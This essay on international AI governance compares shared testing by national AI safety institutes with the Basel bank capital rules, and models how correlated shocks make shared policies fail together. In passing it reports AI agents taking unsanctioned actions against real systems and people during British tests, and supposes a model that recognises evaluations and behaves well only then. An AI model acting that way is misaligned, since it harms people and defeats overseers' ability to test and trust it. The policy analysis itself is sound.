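Few governments have the staff, computing power and access to test a frontier model alone. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places without a frontier developer of their own, including the EU, Britain and Japan. It reports that outside evaluators get days with a model, not weeks. Institutes that agree on methods can divide the testing among themselves in that time and compare results.

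Sharing a design also provides some backup when one country's institute stops publishing. In July 2026, a month after the American testing center had to pause its public reports, Britain's institute published an account of AI agents taking unsanctioned actions against real systems and people during tests, as Schwab and colleagues note. The institute had recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. Government evidence on misbehaving agents was therefore still available, though the White House showed that September that it could also interrupt Britain's access to models.

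A third supposed benefit is fewer conflicting duties for companies. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that diverging rules raise compliance costs and make it harder to hold anyone accountable. Its example is a healthcare algorithm that follows the EU's strict data rules but might break American state laws permitting wider collection of biometric data. The example doesn't work, because a law that permits collection doesn't require it, so the company can obey both laws by following the stricter one. Companies can meet many duties on frontier developers the same way. A company with 15 days to report an incident in California and two in the EU can report to both within two days. Companies face duplicated work more often than conflicting duties.

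Complying with several countries' rules may add little cost. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that building the model is the expensive part, so a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork. A counterargument is that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, so companies that sign it would probably follow it worldwide. If so, other countries get some of the code's benefits, and any errors in it, without adopting it.

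### Independent failures and shared ones

The probability that every government drops a shared policy depends on whether their decisions are linked. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five governments have the same policy and each has a 0.3 probability of dropping it over some period. If their decisions are independent, the probability that all five drop it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%.

Now suppose there is also a 0.1 probability of a common shock that makes all five drop the policy. If the shock doesn't happen, they decide independently as before. The probability of losing the policy everywhere becomes:

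0.1 + (0.9 × 0.3⁵) ≈ 0.102, or about 10.2%

That is 42 times higher, and adding more governments hardly reduces it. With ten governments, the independent risk would fall to about 0.0006%, but the total would stay at 10% because the shock affects all of them.

Sharing a design might also make each government less likely to drop it, for instance by making testing cost less. The last row of the table covers the case where sharing halves the ordinary risk but exposes every government to the shock.

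| Assumptions | Average number of governments that drop the policy | Chance that all five drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risk of 0.3 each | 1.5 | 0.24% |
| The same, plus a common shock of 0.1 | 1.9 | 10.2% |
| Independent risk of 0.15 each, plus a common shock of 0.1 | 1.2 | 10.0% |

The governments in the last row lose the policy less often on average than those in the first row, but they are far more likely to all lose it. Whether that is better overall depends on how bad it would be if no government tested models.

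The most plausible shock to hit many governments' AI policies at once is a loss of access to models. Most institutes rely on a few American companies to grant that access. If those companies stopped cooperating, or the White House issued a lasting order to keep models in the US, all the foreign institutes would be affected together. A technical change could also undermine compute thresholds. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, but both measure training computation, so both would miss dangerous models that could be trained with very little of it. Similarly, if a model could recognise a standard test and behave well during it, every institute using that test would be falsely reassured.

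The example is simplified, because governments seldom keep a policy unchanged or drop it entirely. Most of the changes in 2025 and 2026 weakened policies or moved them to other agencies, and no shock has yet ended government testing everywhere.

Another shared weakness is the small number of experts. METR, which helped companies design their safety frameworks, also tests models for developers before release. According to Schwab and colleagues, it also has a contract to help the EU's AI Office with methods for assessing loss of control. METR may well be the best organisation for this work, but if it misjudged how a model might escape control, the same error could affect a company's policy, its test results and the regulator's check on both.

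More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks every frontier company to embed several evaluation organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree. This would ease the shortage of viewpoints, but less if the companies chose all the evaluators. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies pick. This is an exaggeration, since governments test some models, but a company that picks its assessors can avoid the ones most likely to find fault.

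### Three failures of borrowing

A shared design can also fail in one country while working in another. Each of the three AI policy ideas has a case that fits one of the causes of failed transfer that David Dolowitz and David Marsh describe.

The institutes are the best example of uninformed transfer. Japan opened its own two months before Politico reported that Britain was having trouble getting early access to models, so Japanese officials couldn't have known how reliable voluntary access would be. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, and only the EU's has the power to act on what it finds.

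The policy transfer to South Korea was incomplete. The government adopted a compute threshold and duties to manage risk, but Schwab and colleagues found nothing in the AI Basic Act or its decree like the EU's channel for reporting serious incidents. The nearest equivalent was in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. In summer 2026 the government was consulting on a notice that might fill part of the gap.

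Canada's voluntary code for AI companies looks like a case of inappropriate transfer, if officials took the idea from the White House commitments. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the code carried little weight because major frontier developers had not signed it. President Biden's officials were dealing with companies that were based in the United States and expected regulation there, while Canada had much less to threaten them with.

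### What happened with bank capital rules

Banking has a longer record of countries sharing rules, including the errors in them. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors, set the first worldwide standards for capital, which is roughly the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, explains how these standards helped spread the 2008 financial crisis.

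Before the crisis, a bank had to hold capital worth 8% of its assets, after multiplying the value of each asset by a "risk weight". A $1,000 loan to a business had a weight of 100%, so it required $80 of capital. A $1,000 mortgage had a weight of 50% and required $40. Highly rated securities backed by mortgages required only $16 per $1,000. The $40 required for one mortgage could therefore support $2,500 of these securities.

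The low weight for mortgages was reasonable in the 1980s, when lenders mostly gave them to people with good credit. By the mid-2000s many borrowers had poor credit, but rating agencies gave securities backed by their loans the same high ratings, and the capital rules treated these securities as equally safe. Banks in many countries had the same incentive to buy them. When American borrowers began to default, investors couldn't tell which banks held the bad loans and stopped lending to them. Many banks then had to sell similar assets at the same time, which pushed prices down further.

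Romano's best evidence is a comparison with investors that the Basel rules did not cover. Banks held more of these securities than insurers, pension funds, mutual funds or hedge funds did, and had more of their money concentrated in them, which suggests the rules influenced what banks bought. She concedes that banks might have copied one another anyway, and that American regulators could have demanded more capital on their own. She doesn't object to every common rule, since a simple limit on borrowing, applied everywhere, would not have steered banks toward the same assets.

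Levinson (2010), in *Faulty Basel*, also concluded that decades of international agreements had done little to prevent the 2008 financial crisis. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, criticized Basel III, the reform that followed, for still ignoring the danger of large banks being so alike.

The rules also spread to countries they didn't suit. *Mind the gap* (Beck, Jones and Knaack, 2019) cites a 2015 survey in which 90 of 100 jurisdictions outside the Basel Committee were adopting parts of its second set of rules or preparing to. Many poorer countries had simple banking systems. Even the simpler rules relied on credit ratings, and some of these countries had no national rating agency. Their governments often adopted the rules to reassure foreign investors and regulators. Widespread adoption was therefore poor evidence that the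 rules worked, and the number of AI safety institutes calls for the same caution.

### How far the comparison holds

Compute thresholds are the closest match to the Basel risk weights. Both use a simple number as a proxy for a danger that regulators can't measure directly, and new financial products or AI training methods can make these numbers misleading.

But the incentives differ. Risk weights affected what banks bought every day, while crossing a compute threshold mostly means more testing and reporting. A developer might train a model just below the threshold to avoid that work, but it has less reason than banks did to change its whole business.

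AI rules are also much less uniform than the Basel rules. Schwab and colleagues looked at rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in twenty jurisdictions. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Most provisions that called for a test didn't say what counted as passing, so governments can't all be enforcing the same wrong threshold. For now a common error is more likely in testing methods, which the international network of institutes is trying to align.

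Variety is probably more useful in AI testing than in banking, because the same model reaches many countries. If five institutes test it in five different ways, only one has to find a dangerous flaw, provided it tells the others. But for protecting a model's weights, a strict common minimum is more useful than five national approaches, because a thief needs only one badly guarded copy.

Adding testers can still backfire. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, an article on protecting American nuclear facilities, Scott Sagan warns that more security forces may produce less security. This can happen when people relax because they expect someone else to catch the problem. An AI company might test its own model less if it knew that several institutes would check it.

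### Common goals with different methods

Governments can coordinate their rules without making them identical. *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance* (Sabel and Zeitlin, 2011) describes an arrangement in which central and local bodies agree on provisional goals and ways to measure progress. Local bodies pursue the goals in their own way and, in return, report regularly and let their peers compare the results. Everyone then revises the goals and rules based on what they learn.

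Romano proposed something similar for banks in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014). A country could depart from the Basel rules if other regulators reviewed its plan first and then monitored the effects. They would withdraw permission if the departure increased risk to the global financial system. In AI, one government might choose which models to scrutinize based on how much computation was used to train them, and another based on test results. Both could publish which dangerous models their method had missed.

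The network of AI institutes has the first two parts of Sabel and Zeitlin's arrangement, at least in outline. Its members share broad aims and some guidance, and each runs its own programme. The 2026 Paris Declaration promises findings in a standard format, which would help with the third part, but only some members signed it, and none has to defend poor results before the others. Revision is also weak. For example, the EU must update its compute threshold but has no timetable for doing so.

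Sabel and Zeitlin admit that one powerful participant may be able to veto a common solution, and that several of the arrangements they studied were too new to judge. In AI, the United States could easily be that participant, since it can withhold both its own results and the models that others want to test.

### A central body or many national ones

Proposals for a central body start from the fear that one unsafe project anywhere could harm everyone. Belfield suggests an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to harmonise national rules and monitor whether governments follow them. Countries without certified rules would not be allowed to import the most advanced AI chips. This restriction could work because the chips are hard to make. Many steps in their supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each item under the main nuclear export controls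 has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

The plan depends on that bottleneck. Belfield says the case for it would be much weaker if more computation stopped making models better, if training became far more efficient, or if developers could spread training across many sites. A single agency could also become a common point of failure, because every country that relied on it would be affected if its main members stopped cooperating or its inspectors used a bad test.

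Scholefield and colleagues propose a hybrid in which a treaty would set one compute threshold, and a network of national institutes would audit developers above it and could pause their work. This would spread the audits among many bodies, but a badly chosen threshold would still be wrong everywhere. The threshold would also need frequent revision. Under one proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review, governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to adjust it, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think it may need changing every couple of months. Romano found that changing the Basel rules was slow because so many countries had to agree, so even the annual schedule seems optimistic.

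In September 2026, more than 30 countries, led by Finland and Norway, called for compulsory testing of AI models before release. They also proposed exploring a new international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and bring governments together when models crossed capability thresholds. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the testing but is wary of the institution, and would rather build expertise in many countries and connect it.

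Komaitis uses internet security as a model. In 1988 the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet, and the first response was disorganised. Networks, industries and countries then set up their own emergency teams, which from 1990 shared information through a common forum. Komaitis expects national AI evaluators to notice different things, such as a problem in a local language that a Silicon Valley tester would miss. This approach assumes that different teams make different mistakes and that at least one will notice a danger in time.

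It also assumes that the institutes can get access to models. An internet security team could examine its own network, but an AI institute usually needs a company's permission to examine a closed model, and without access, twenty skilled institutes would be no more robust than one. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet and wants accredited institutes to have agreed access to models. A central body or a very united group of countries would have to negotiate that access with the companies and their governments.

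Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress toward global governance may become politically possible only after a crisis. According to Schwab and colleagues, Chatham House also thinks coordination would then work only where governments already had institutions to build on. Governments that want a central body would therefore still need capable national testers first. Having several would also make the new body's design less likely to reflect only the failure that had just happened.
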